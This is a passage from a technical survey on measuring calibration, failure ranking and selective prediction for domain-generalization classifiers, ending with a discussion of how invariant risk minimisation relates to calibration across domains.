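AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures failure ranking. Pick one correct and one wrong prediction at random. AUROC is the probability that the correct one has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

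Pairing each of C's 60 correct predictions with each of its 40 wrong ones gives 2,400 pairs. The correct prediction has the higher confidence in 1,575 pairs, the two are tied in 750, and the wrong one is higher in 75. Counting each tie as half, C scores (1,575 + 375) / 2,400 = 0.81. A and B tie on every pair, so they score 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

Only the order of the confidences affects AUROC. Halving every confidence would leave AUROC unchanged, so it doesn't measure calibration. It doesn't measure accuracy either, since a classifier that is wrong on most images can still score 1 if its few correct predictions are its most confident ones.

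The risk-coverage curve shows what happens if the classifier answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold $\tau$ and leaves the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of images it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on them:

$$\mathrm{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{i : c_i \ge \tau\}}{N} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{i : c_i \ge \tau,\ i \text{ wrong}\}}{\#\{i : c_i \ge \tau\}}$$

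The curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold. At $\tau = 0.95$, C answers half the images with a risk of 10%, and at $\tau = 0.60$ it answers all of them with a risk of 40%. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compare a classifier's ranking with a perfect one, which would accept every correct prediction before any wrong one. If overall accuracy is $a$, a perfect ranking gives 100% accuracy up to a coverage of $a$, and $a/c$ at any higher coverage $c$. At half coverage, C's accuracy is therefore 10 points below the best possible, and A's and B's are 40 points below.

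Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it (AURC), but this depends heavily on overall accuracy. A variant, E-AURC, subtracts the area that a perfect ranking would give at the same accuracy, which only partly removes this dependence. *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) compares two classifiers that give every input the same confidence, one with 20% accuracy and one with 80%. Neither ranks its inputs, yet E-AURC is 0.32 for the first and 0.18 for the second, where lower is better. AURC also gives too much weight to the few mistakes made at the highest confidence. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) reduces that weight by proposing an area based on accepted mistakes as a share of all images, not only the accepted ones.

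A single point on the curve, such as the share of images the classifier can answer at 95% accuracy, may be more useful to a hospital. Galil and colleagues compare two ImageNet classifiers. EfficientNet-V2-XL has the higher overall accuracy and the better AURC, but no threshold brings its accuracy above 95%. ViT-B/32-SAM stays above 95% at every coverage below one half.

### Bins and sample size

Chance alone makes ECE positive. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 200 predictions, all with a confidence of about 0.8, and these are split into ten bins of 20, each bin will contain about 16 correct predictions on average. The actual number varies from bin to bin, and ECE counts a deviation in either direction as an error. The average ECE is therefore about 0.07, although the true calibration error is zero.

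Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured this bias in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* by simulating classifiers whose true calibration error they knew. With fewer than 500 images, they could reliably detect miscalibration only if it was above 10%, and they needed more than 10,000 images to detect miscalibration of 2%. After DomainBed's 80/20 split, an average PACS domain provides about 2,000 images for testing, or about 500 for validation if it is a source. A result from one PACS target therefore can't reliably distinguish a classifier with a true calibration error of 2% from a perfectly calibrated one. The bias is also largest for the best-calibrated classifiers, so it tends to shrink the measured difference between a well-calibrated method and a poorly calibrated one.

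ECE is less accurate with too many bins or too few. Using more bins leaves fewer predictions in each, which makes the estimate noisier. With too few bins, overconfident and underconfident predictions can fall in the same bin and cancel out. If half the predictions in a bin have 95% confidence and 85% accuracy, and the other half have 85% confidence and 95% accuracy, the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so it adds nothing to ECE. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports such underestimates with the standard 15 bins.

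When Nixon and colleagues ranked several recalibration methods using 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins, the average correlation between the rankings was only 0.37 with equal-width bins and 0.59 with equal-size bins. Roelofs and colleagues also found less bias with equal-size bins. They recommend using the largest number of equal-size bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. Choosing a recalibration method with this version of ECE led to the same choice as using their best estimate of the true error for 7 of 10 networks, compared with 3 for the standard ECE.

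### Averages that hide a bad domain

Computing ECE for each domain and then averaging prevents the cancellation between domains seen in Wald and colleagues' two hospitals, but the average can still hide a high ECE in one domain. Suppose a method has an ECE of 0.02 on three of the four PACS domains and 0.18 on the fourth, sketches. Its average of 0.06 is better than that of a method with 0.07 on all four, but the first method is the worse choice for classifying sketches.

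This also happens within a domain, for example between two scanners in one hospital. Lane describes a diagram that splits each confidence bin into the two groups of inputs whose accuracies differ most. Drawing it requires the input features as well as the logits, so a team has to save both.

### Low calibration error without knowledge

A classifier can have a low ECE and still be inaccurate. With four equally common classes, a classifier that gives each class a probability of 0.25 on every image has an ECE of zero and an accuracy of 25%. Liu and colleagues found that choosing checkpoints by source ECE alone usually picks the untrained network on OfficeHome.

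Trained networks can also lose what they know. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, re-examined a published recommendation on histogram binning, which replaces each probability with the frequency observed in its bin. Gupta and Ramdas had reported in 2022 that it works best without the usual last step, which rescales the probabilities to sum to one. They judged it by class-wise calibration error alone. Resin split the Brier scores of the same predictions, averaged over seven networks (all values but accuracy are multiplied by 100):

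| CIFAR-100 | Miscalibration | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.039 | 0.327 | 77.5% |
| Histogram binning, no rescaling | 0.003 | 0.865 | 48.3% |
| Smoothed isotonic regression, rescaled | 0.033 | 0.320 | 77.3% |

Histogram binning had by far the lowest miscalibration, but more than half of its predictions were wrong. Isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the original probability rises, improved calibration only a little but gave the best Brier score. Accuracy or a proper score would have revealed this problem, so a paper that reports a lower ECE without either has not shown an improvement.

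### One name for several quantities

Two papers can both report "ECE" and mean different things. Some average the absolute gaps, some average the squared gaps, and Roelofs and colleagues take the square root of the averaged squares. For the three classifiers, the choice changes the result a great deal:

| How the gaps are combined | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average absolute gap | 0.30 | 0 | 0.175 |
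| Average squared gap | 0.09 | 0 | 0.046 |
| Square root of the average squared gap | 0.30 | 0 | 0.215 |

For networks chosen by source accuracy, Liu and colleagues report an average target ECE of 2.77 on OfficeHome. This is their squared gap, computed with soft bins (each prediction counts partly towards several neighbouring ones) and multiplied by 100. The average gap could therefore be as large as 17 points, although a reader used to percentages would assume it was under three. Their class-wise error also has two versions. The main one weights all classes equally, and the one in the side experiment weights them by how common they are.

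The Brier score has a similar problem. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) divides it by the number of classes, which makes it seven times smaller on PACS than the sum given above. Resin defines it as a sum, but the values in the results fit only the divided version.

### Rankings that change with the metric

Galil and colleagues compared 523 trained ImageNet classifiers and found that those with better failure ranking tended to have lower ECE, with a rank correlation of −0.44 between AUROC and ECE. The correlation differed widely between families of networks. It was −0.74 among 33 ResNets but +0.76 among 28 XCiT networks, where better ranking went with worse calibration. Studies of DG methods that each test one type of network could therefore disagree about whether ranking and calibration improve together.

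Changes to training can also affect the two metrics differently. Pre-training on a larger image collection improved ECE slightly but made AUROC worse. Distillation, in which a network learns from the outputs of another, usually improved both.

Results on temperature scaling differ. Galil and colleagues found that it usually improved AUROC, while Rabanser and Papernot found that it improves calibration but hardly changes the ranking. A temperature can change the order of the inputs only when there are more than two classes, because confidence then depends on more than the gap between the top two logits. For example, logits of 2, 1.5 and −5 give a confidence of 0.62, and logits of 2, 1 and 1 give 0.58. At $T = 0.5$ the values are 0.73 and 0.79, so the order flips. In the study by Galil and colleagues, networks with a fitted temperature above one tended to lose AUROC. A temperature above one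 lowers confidence, so correcting overconfidence may worsen failure ranking.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared methods instead of networks. They gave 18 uncertainty methods the same ResNet-50, tuned each one, and ran it five times on ImageNet. The best method depended on the task:

- Two evidential methods, which train the network to output a distribution over possible class probabilities, were clearly best at failure ranking. They were also less accurate, and lost this advantage when the task was to answer accurately after deferring some images.
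- Temperature scaling and an approximate Bayesian method had much lower ECE than an ordinary network, but ranked failures no better.
- A method based on distance from the training data was best at spotting lightly corrupted images, but couldn't tell correct from wrong predictions on ordinary ones.

The results also depended on the dataset. On 9 of 13 tasks, the ranking of methods on CIFAR-10 had a correlation of 0.5 or less with the ranking on ImageNet. As corruption grew, AUROC for failure ranking fell along with accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it stayed almost constant, even when accuracy dropped below 25%. Failure ranking can therefore hold steady when accuracy falls sharply, but a team has to test this on its own data. Neither study included DG methods, so their results don't show which metrics invariance training or mixup would improve.

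### What to report for each target domain

A comparison of DG methods should give at least these results for every target domain:

- Accuracy and the number of test images.
- ECE with absolute gaps and bins of equal size, along with the number of bins. Average confidence minus accuracy is worth adding, because ECE is the same for an overconfident and an underconfident classifier.
- NLL and the Brier score, with a note on whether the Brier score is a sum over classes or an average.
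- AUROC for correct against wrong predictions.
- Selective risk at a fixed coverage such as 80%, or coverage at an accuracy that the application requires.

Papers should report class-wise calibration error if users act on more than the top prediction. Each result also needs a confidence interval. Lane describes bootstrapping, which resamples the test images with replacement many times and recomputes the metric each time. To compare IRM with ERM, a team should evaluate both on the same resampled images and compute the interval for the difference between them. Bootstrapping captures only the variation from the choice of test images, so the team still has to retrain each method several times. It also doesn't correct the bias in ECE. A paper that reports an average over domains should report the worst domain's result alongside it.

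## Separating calibration from accuracy

DG methods are meant to raise accuracy on the target domain. When an overconfident classifier becomes more accurate, its ECE falls even if its confidence doesn't change. A paper that reports better accuracy and better calibration may therefore be reporting the same improvement twice. Readers need the classifier's mean confidence to tell whether it is.

### Why ECE depends on accuracy

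Write $\bar c$ for the mean confidence and $a$ for the accuracy. Both are averages over the bins, weighted by bin size, so the difference between them is the weighted average of the gaps in the bins. ECE averages the same gaps after removing their signs, which can only make the result larger:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(b) - \mathrm{acc}(b)\bigr| \;\ge\; \Bigl|\sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(b) - \mathrm{acc}(b)\bigr)\Bigr| = |\bar c - a|$$

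The two sides are equal when the bins are all overconfident or all underconfident, because the errors then don't cancel. Classifier C from the previous section is overconfident in both of its bins, so the difference between its mean confidence of 0.775 and its accuracy of 0.60 equals its ECE of 0.175. When some bins are overconfident and others are underconfident, the bound can be useless. Suppose half the predictions have a confidence of 0.9 and are right 80% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.5 and are right 60% of the time. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so the bound is zero, but ECE is 0.10.

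*Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* proves the same bound in a different form. Let $o$ be the average confidence on wrong predictions and $u$ the average of one minus confidence on correct ones. Then

$$\mathrm{ECE} \ge \bigl|\,o\,(1-a) - u\,a\,\bigr|$$

and the expression inside the bars is again $\bar c - a$. This version shows the ways in which an overconfident classifier can lower its ECE. It can make fewer mistakes, or be less confident when it is wrong, but it can also be less confident when it is right. The last of these makes failure ranking worse, and ECE rewards it all the same.

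Now suppose a classifier is overconfident in every bin, and a new training method raises its accuracy by $g$ points without changing its mean confidence. If every bin is still overconfident, ECE falls by exactly $g$ points. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, work through the simplest case, a model that gives every answer the same confidence $q$. Its ECE is $q - a$ if it is overconfident, and its Brier score on correctness is $q^2 + a(1 - 2q)$, which also falls as accuracy rises if $q$ is above one half. Classifier A from the previous section reports 0.90 on every image. If it got 70 of 100 images right instead of 60, the scores would change like this:

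| | 60% accuracy | 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Brier score on correctness | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| NLL on correctness | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| AUROC for failure ranking | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Three of the four scores improve, but A's confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The lower ECE is useful, since a stated 90% is closer to the truth when 70% of the answers are right, but it isn't a separate benefit from the higher accuracy.

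Making an underconfident classifier more accurate at the same mean confidence would instead raise its ECE. Most of Koyun's pathology classifiers were underconfident before any shift.

### ERM and VREx on two datasets

The checkpoint study by Liu and colleagues reports ordinary ECE, with absolute gaps and 15 bins, for ERM and VREx in a small experiment. VREx is a DG method that penalises differences in risk (average loss) between the source domains. The results here are for the target domain, with the checkpoint chosen by source accuracy. The paper does not report mean confidence. The values here are the sum of accuracy and ECE, rounded after adding, which is correct if every bin is overconfident.

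| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | ECE | Implied mean confidence | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita | ERM | 46.2% | 32.3 | 78.5% | 2.49 |
| Terra Incognita | VREx | 40.5% | 26.2 | 66.6% | 2.25 |
| OfficeHome | ERM | 65.8% | 11.7 | 77.4% | 1.50 |
| OfficeHome | VREx | 57.6% | 13.7 | 71.3% | 1.94 |

VREx is less accurate than ERM on both datasets, but it is better calibrated on Terra Incognita and worse calibrated on OfficeHome. On Terra Incognita, its accuracy is 5.7 points lower and its implied confidence is about 11.9 points lower, so its ECE is 6.1 points lower. On OfficeHome, its accuracy is 8.2 points lower but its implied confidence is only about 6.2 points lower, so its ECE is 2.1 points higher. A paper that tested only one of these datasets could have concluded that penalising differences in risk improves calibration or that it worsens it, depending on the dataset.

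A temperature above one could also lower ERM's confidence on Terra Incognita to VREx's level. If ERM's mean confidence fell to 66.6%, it would exceed accuracy by 20.4 points, compared with 26.2 for VREx. Temperature could also account for much of the difference in NLL. Terra Incognita has ten classes, so a uniform classifier has an NLL of $\ln 10 = 2.30$. ERM's NLL is worse than that, even though ERM is right on nearly half the images. A very high temperature brings any classifier's predictions close to uniform, so the best temperature for the target would reduce ERM's NLL to 2.30 or below and close at least three-quarters of the gap to VREx. VREx would also gain from its own best temperature, and we can't tell which method would then be ahead without the logits. A developer without target labels also wouldn't know which temperature to use.

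These numbers call for caution for two reasons. First, the implied confidences are only upper limits, because some bins may be underconfident. This matters more on OfficeHome, where ECE is smaller and a few underconfident bins could change the comparison. Second, each row averages 36 runs (four target domains, three hyperparameter settings and three repeats), so it includes settings that a developer would have rejected after a search. VREx with a well-chosen penalty might have quite different accuracy and confidence.

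### A hundred pre-trained networks

A difference in accuracy can also come from the pre-trained network. *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection* (Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues, 2023) compared 100 pre-trained networks with between 3 million and about 600 million parameters. They were fine-tuned on four DomainBed datasets and on Camelyon17, with one domain of each dataset as the target in the main experiments. Learning rates and weight decay were chosen by accuracy on the source domains.

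In general, the networks with higher target accuracy had lower ECE on the target. Both improved with the size of the network and with the size of its pre-training collection, and ECE fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of parameters. For accuracy, Naganuma and colleagues also compared the effect of the network with the effect of the training algorithm:

| Target accuracy | ERM, ResNet-50 | Best algorithm, ResNet-50 | ERM, best network |
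|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 88.1% | 89.1% | 96.7% |
| OfficeHome | 62.7% | 64.7% | 87.4% |
| DomainNet | 58.4% | 59.5% | 77.8% |
| VLCS | 76.4% | 77.5% | 82.2% |

Changing the algorithm improved accuracy by one or two points, while keeping ERM and changing the network improved it by between 5.8 and 24.7 points. The comparison is uneven, because the networks behind the larger gains are vision transformers with 3 to 12 times as many parameters as a ResNet-50, and the ResNet-50 results come from DomainBed rather than from new runs. The calibration results compare networks, not DG algorithms, so they can't show that the choice of network matters more than the algorithm for calibration, although that seems likely. They do show that a DG method tested on a larger network than its baseline can have a lower ECE because of the network alone.

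Naganuma and colleagues suggest that larger networks are less prone to domain-specific overconfidence, perhaps because they learn more invariant features. The larger networks' higher accuracy could also explain their lower ECE. Mean confidence can't exceed 100%, so a classifier with accuracy $a$ that is overconfident in every bin has an ECE of at most $1 - a$. This limit is 12.6 points for the best network on OfficeHome and 37.3 for the ResNet-50 with ERM. ECE would tend to fall as accuracy rises even if all 100 networks had the same mean confidence. For the results to favour Naganuma and colleagues' explanation, larger networks would have to be less confident than smaller ones of equal accuracy, or at least less confident on their mistakes.

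The exceptions are informative because accuracy can't explain them:

- VGG networks and MLP-Mixers did not follow the trend towards better accuracy and calibration with size.
- EfficientNets were poorly calibrated after fine-tuning. More elaborate pre-training raised their accuracy but did not always lower their ECE.
- CLIP networks, which learned from images paired with text, classified the targets without any fine-tuning. Their accuracy was close to that of the other networks, but their ECE got worse as the image network grew.
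- Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered accuracy on PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet but reportedly improved ECE. This last exception is shaky, because an appendix finds no clear trend in the same ECE plots.

On Camelyon17, the dataset closest to the fourth-hospital example, every network was more than 90% accurate with an ECE near zero. The larger ones were still slightly better, but the differences were too small to conclude much about individual networks.

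Other work agrees that accuracy and calibration often improve together, though not at a fixed rate. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found a strong positive correlation between ECE and error rate in every family of networks it tested, over a wide range of shifts. A power law, $\mathrm{ECE} = \alpha \cdot \mathrm{error}^k$, fitted some families well, but the families differed consistently from one another. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023) found the correlation on CIFAR-10 among networks with more than 90% accuracy, but not when less accurate ones were included. In medical models that combine images and text, *MVC-Bench* (2026) found that even the sign of the correlation depended on the calibration method and the underlying network. Subtracting the effect of accuracy from an ECE therefore requires estimating that effect on the same dataset and the same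 kind of network.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

Since $|\bar c - a| \le \mathrm{ECE}$, a classifier's mean confidence estimates its accuracy to within its ECE, and computing mean confidence takes no labels. The fourth hospital will have thousands of unlabelled images soon after it installs the classifier, so if the classifier were well calibrated there, the hospital could estimate its accuracy from its mean confidence on those images. But the hospital can't measure the ECE without labels, so it can't tell how far off the estimate might be. For ERM on Terra Incognita, the estimate would have been about 78%, while the actual accuracy was 46%.

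Researchers have tried to predict target accuracy better than average confidence does. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source validation images above it equals the source accuracy, then uses the share of target images above the same threshold as the predicted target accuracy. Difference of confidences (DoC) bases its estimate on the change in average confidence between source and target.

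Another approach ignores confidence and counts how often networks agree. It builds on accuracy on the line, the linear relation between source and target accuracy. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when this pattern holds, agreement between two networks follows a line too, and *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) describes how to use it. The developer measures agreement between many pairs of networks on source and target images, then fits a line. The line for accuracy has the same slope and intercept, so the developer can use it to predict a network's target accuracy from its source accuracy. If the fitted line were $y = 1.2x - 0.3$, for example, a network with 90% source accuracy should reach 78% on the target.

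Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten such predictors on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained networks. They scored each predictor by the rank correlation between its predictions and the networks' true accuracies, so 1 means that it put the networks in exactly the right order. These are the results for the predictors described above on datasets that DG papers use:

| Dataset | ATC | DoC | Agreement |
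|---|---|---|---|
| NICO++ | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| OfficeHome | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| PACS | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| DomainNet | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| VLCS | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 |

Agreement is best on four of the first five datasets if near-ties with ATC on NICO++ count in its favour, but no predictor is reliable everywhere. On Camelyon17, the networks that agreed more with the others tended to be less accurate. That is bad for the hospital, although it fits the finding that accuracy on the line fails on this dataset. The predictors also did badly on three datasets where some groups are rare in training and a spurious feature is strong. Yu, Li and colleagues suggest that overconfidence is the reason, since a network that has learned to link blond hair with women can be confidently wrong about blond men.

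In theory, predicting accuracy from agreement should depend on calibration. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes the underlying result, that if an ensemble of the networks is well calibrated, the rate at which they disagree equals their error rate. In practice, calibration seems to matter less. Yu, Li and colleagues compared ImageNet-R, which contains artworks, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes, with RxRx1, a set of cell images from different laboratory batches. Calibration error was much higher on RxRx1, but agreement still ranked the networks better there (a rank correlation of 0.98, against 0.93 on ImageNet-R). Accurately predicting which network will do best is therefore no evidence that any network's confidence is calibrated. Rank correlation ignores the size of the errors, which makes this result less surprising. A predictor that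 overestimated every network's accuracy by 20 points would still score 1.

The benchmark also has a little evidence on DG training. On PACS, the rank correlation of ATC was 0.71 for networks trained with ERM, 0.78 with mixup and 0.74 with CORAL. The correlation for agreement fell from 0.91 with ERM to 0.85 with mixup and 0.89 with CORAL. Mixup may make confidence a slightly better guide to which network is more accurate, but this is one dataset, and the correlation for DoC hardly changed.

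### How to make a fair claim

A team needs labelled target images to claim that a DG method improves calibration by more than its accuracy explains. The team should use these images only for this analysis, after choosing its models.

The most direct way to separate calibration from accuracy is to compare the DG model with ERM models that have the same target accuracy. A DomainBed search already produces ERM models of varying accuracy, and training other network sizes would add more. The team can plot ECE against accuracy for all of them, separately for each target domain, and check whether the DG models lie below the ERM curve. It should not build the curve from early checkpoints alone, because a network that has barely started training may be both inaccurate and underconfident, which makes it a poor guide to a finished network of the same accuracy.

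To control for accuracy, Yang and colleagues match predictions instead of models. One of their methods keeps only the inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong. Another keeps every input but reweights the more accurate model's predictions until its accuracy equals the other's. At the average accuracies on Terra Incognita, this would give each correct ERM prediction a weight of 0.88 and each mistake a weight of 1.11. They tested their methods on language models, where a larger advantage in accuracy tended to come with a larger advantage in ECE (the correlation was −0.67, negative because lower ECE is better). In 72% of 120 comparisons, at least one of their three methods changed which model looked better calibrated.

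Yang and colleagues recommend reweighting as the default, but it can penalise a well-calibrated model. Suppose a classifier gives every image a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, so its ECE is zero. Reweighting it to match a second classifier with 60% accuracy raises its ECE to 0.20. If the second classifier gives every image a confidence of 0.65, its ECE is only 0.05, so it scores better. The reweighted score shows how the first classifier's confidence would look if it made more mistakes, which is a useful check on overconfidence but doesn't measure calibration on the target. For DG methods, it makes more sense to match models first and use reweighting as a second check.

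The team should report mean confidence, $\bar c$, alongside accuracy, $a$. If every bin is overconfident for both methods, the change in ECE equals the change in mean confidence minus the change in accuracy, so readers can see whether a method lowered ECE by being right more often or by being less confident. If ECE is clearly larger than $|\bar c - a|$, some bins are overconfident and others underconfident, and the team should also show the results for each bin.

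Comparisons of DG methods should be repeated after temperature scaling. Scaling changes mean confidence but not accuracy, so the repeat tests whether a DG method does anything that one fitted number could not. Each method should get its own temperature, fitted on the same source validation images. Scaling can change which method performs best. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) reports that averaging ensembles' predictions over altered copies of each ImageNet test image made their log-likelihood worse before temperature scaling but better after it. A temperature fitted on source data may not suit the target, so the paper should report results both before and after scaling. In a separate experiment by Liu and colleagues, source temperatures lowered average target NLL from 2.18 to 1.95, but improved ECE in only five of ten combinations of dataset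 and algorithm.

Fitting a temperature on labelled target images is also useful, but only as a diagnosis. If ERM matches the DG method only with this temperature, the DG method's advantage is that it gets the overall level of confidence right without target data. That would help a hospital that has no labels, but it is a narrower benefit than better uncertainty estimates in general.

**Failure ranking.** AUROC shows whether the method has become better at separating its correct predictions from its mistakes, but it also depends on accuracy. Suppose classifier C got ten more of its 0.60-confidence images right and no confidence changed. Its ECE would fall from 0.175 to 0.075, but its AUROC would also fall, from 0.81 to 0.74, because the mistakes it corrected were the easy ones to rank. *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection* (2023) makes a similar criticism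 of an earlier comparison of ways to detect mistakes, which tested them on models with different error rates. The team should therefore compute AUROC on the models it has already matched for accuracy, along with the selective risk at a fixed coverage.

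## Why invariance across domains should imply calibration

The theoretical argument that invariant risk minimisation (IRM) should improve confidence estimates as well as accuracy assumes that a relation between features and label that holds at three hospitals, for example, also holds at a fourth. It also assumes that IRMv1, the version people train in practice, enforces such a relation.

### The IRM problem and its approximation

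Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, split a network into a part $\Phi$ that turns an image into features and a classifier $w$ that turns the features into a prediction. If $R^e$ is the average loss in domain $e$, IRM solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every source domain } e$$

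Minimising the sum favours accurate predictions, much as ERM does. The constraint requires that no other classifier on the same features would give a lower loss in any source domain. Suppose 90% of cows stand on grass in photographs from one country and 80% in photographs from another. The best way to use the background then differs between the countries, so the features have to exclude the background.

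With squared error or cross-entropy loss, the best classifier on given features outputs the frequency of the label among images with those features. The constraint therefore holds if this frequency is the same in every domain where the features occur.

Each constraint contains its own minimisation, which makes the problem very hard to solve. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed IRMv1, which fixes $w$ at the number 1 and adds a penalty to the loss:

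$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\bigl\|\nabla_{w \,|\, w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\bigr\|^2$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole network, and its outputs are the logits. The gradient measures how fast the loss in domain $e$ changes as a multiplier on all the logits moves away from 1. With $\lambda = 0$, IRMv1 is the same as ERM.

### One correction for every domain

Wald and colleagues apply the same idea to a classifier's output instead of its features. Let $f(X)$ be the probability that a two-class classifier gives to class 1. Wald and colleagues define $f$ as invariant if, at each output value $\alpha$, the true frequency of class 1 is the same in every source domain where that value occurs:

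$$P(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = \alpha,\ e) = P(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = \alpha,\ e')$$

Calibration in every source domain is stricter, because this frequency must also equal $\alpha$. Their Lemma 1 shows that if $f$ is invariant, a single function $g$ makes $g(f(X))$ calibrated in all the source domains without raising the mean squared error in any of them. Conversely, a classifier calibrated in all of them is invariant.

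To prove this, let $g(\alpha)$ be the frequency of class 1 among inputs with output $\alpha$. Invariance makes $g$ the same in every domain, so replacing each $\alpha$ with $g(\alpha)$ calibrates the outputs in all of them. The squared error can't rise, because no function of $f(X)$ has a lower squared error than the true frequency. Conversely, if $f$ is calibrated in two domains, the frequency of class 1 at output $\alpha$ is $\alpha$ in both, so $f$ is invariant across them.

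Suppose a classifier assigns a tumour probability of 0.9 to a group of slides, and at each of the three hospitals 80% of those slides show a tumour. The classifier is overconfident but invariant, and replacing 0.9 with 0.8 corrects the error at every hospital. In the earlier example, where the shares were 85% and 95%, no single replacement would be correct for both.

The lemma shows that an invariant classifier can be made calibrated, but it does not show that IRM training produces calibrated probabilities. The function $g$ can have any shape, so a single temperature may not be enough to calibrate the classifier.

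### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, which they built so that a spurious feature predicts the label better than the real one in the source domains. Handwritten digits from 0 to 4 form one class and digits from 5 to 9 the other. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so shape predicts the label 75% of the time in every domain. They then coloured each digit red or green so that colour predicts the label 90% of the time in one source domain and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test domain.

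A model that uses only shape and always states a confidence of 0.75 is calibrated in all three domains. A model that uses only colour does best on the pooled source data by stating 0.85, if the source domains are the same size. Using both features, the best model for the pooled data still predicts the class that goes with the colour, with a confidence of 0.94 when shape agrees and 0.65 when it doesn't. Here is each model's mean confidence minus its accuracy, in percentage points:

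| Model | Source, colour 90% | Source, colour 80% | Test, colour 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | −5 | +5 | +75 |
| Colour and shape | −4 | +4 | +64 |
| Shape only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both models that use colour are calibrated on the pooled source data because their errors in the two domains cancel. Checking each domain separately reveals a small calibration error, which is the only sign of the much larger error in the test domain.

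The colour-only model's large calibration error in the test domain follows exactly from its small errors in the source domains. Since 0.1 = 8 × 0.8 − 7 × 0.9, the test distribution equals eight times the second source distribution minus seven times the first. The gap between confidence and accuracy combines in the same way, so the model's gap in the test domain is 8 × 5 − 7 × (−5) = 75 points. Wald and colleagues note that calibration in several domains carries over to any domain that is a linear combination of them, so a classifier that is perfectly calibrated in both source domains must also be calibrated in the test domain.

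In practice calibration is never perfect, and these weights magnify the remaining error. One-point errors in opposite directions in the source domains become a 15-point error in the test domain. Ordinary validation sets are too small to rule out one-point errors, given the bias that Roelofs and colleagues measured in ECE.

The trained networks behaved roughly as the arithmetic predicts:

| | Source accuracy | Test accuracy |
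|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

Arjovsky and colleagues also plotted the frequency of class 1 against the logit separately for each domain. IRM's curves were closer together than ERM's, which is direct evidence that IRM made the classifier more invariant. But IRM's curves still differed from each other at extreme logits, where predictions are most confident. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that there were too few images at those logits to detect and remove the differences.

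The result was also hard to reach without information from the test domain. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) report in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's hyperparameters partly by test accuracy but ERM's arbitrarily. *Fishr* (2021) lists the resulting settings, which include a penalty weight of about 91,000. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem ?* (2020) found that the original procedure worked only if the penalty weight jumped up between about 200 and 300 steps into training. Batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values during training, made IRM work more consistently and removed the need for the jump.

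### How many domains are enough?

Real target domains are rarely exact combinations of the source domains, so a guarantee needs other assumptions. In Theorem 1, Wald and colleagues assume that the label has two classes, with the same frequencies in every domain, and that the features follow Gaussian distributions within each class. Some features have the same distributions in every domain, while the mean and covariance of the spurious ones change. They also assume a linear classifier, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability.

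By the theorem, such a classifier gives every spurious feature a weight of zero if it is calibrated in more than $2d$ source domains, where $d$ is the number of spurious features, and those domains are in "general position". This condition rules out certain coincidences between the domains' means and covariances. The classifier is therefore calibrated in every other domain of this form, however the spurious features behave there.

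To see why, consider how the weighted sum relates to the label. In domain $i$, the log-odds of the label rise in a straight line with the sum, with a slope proportional to

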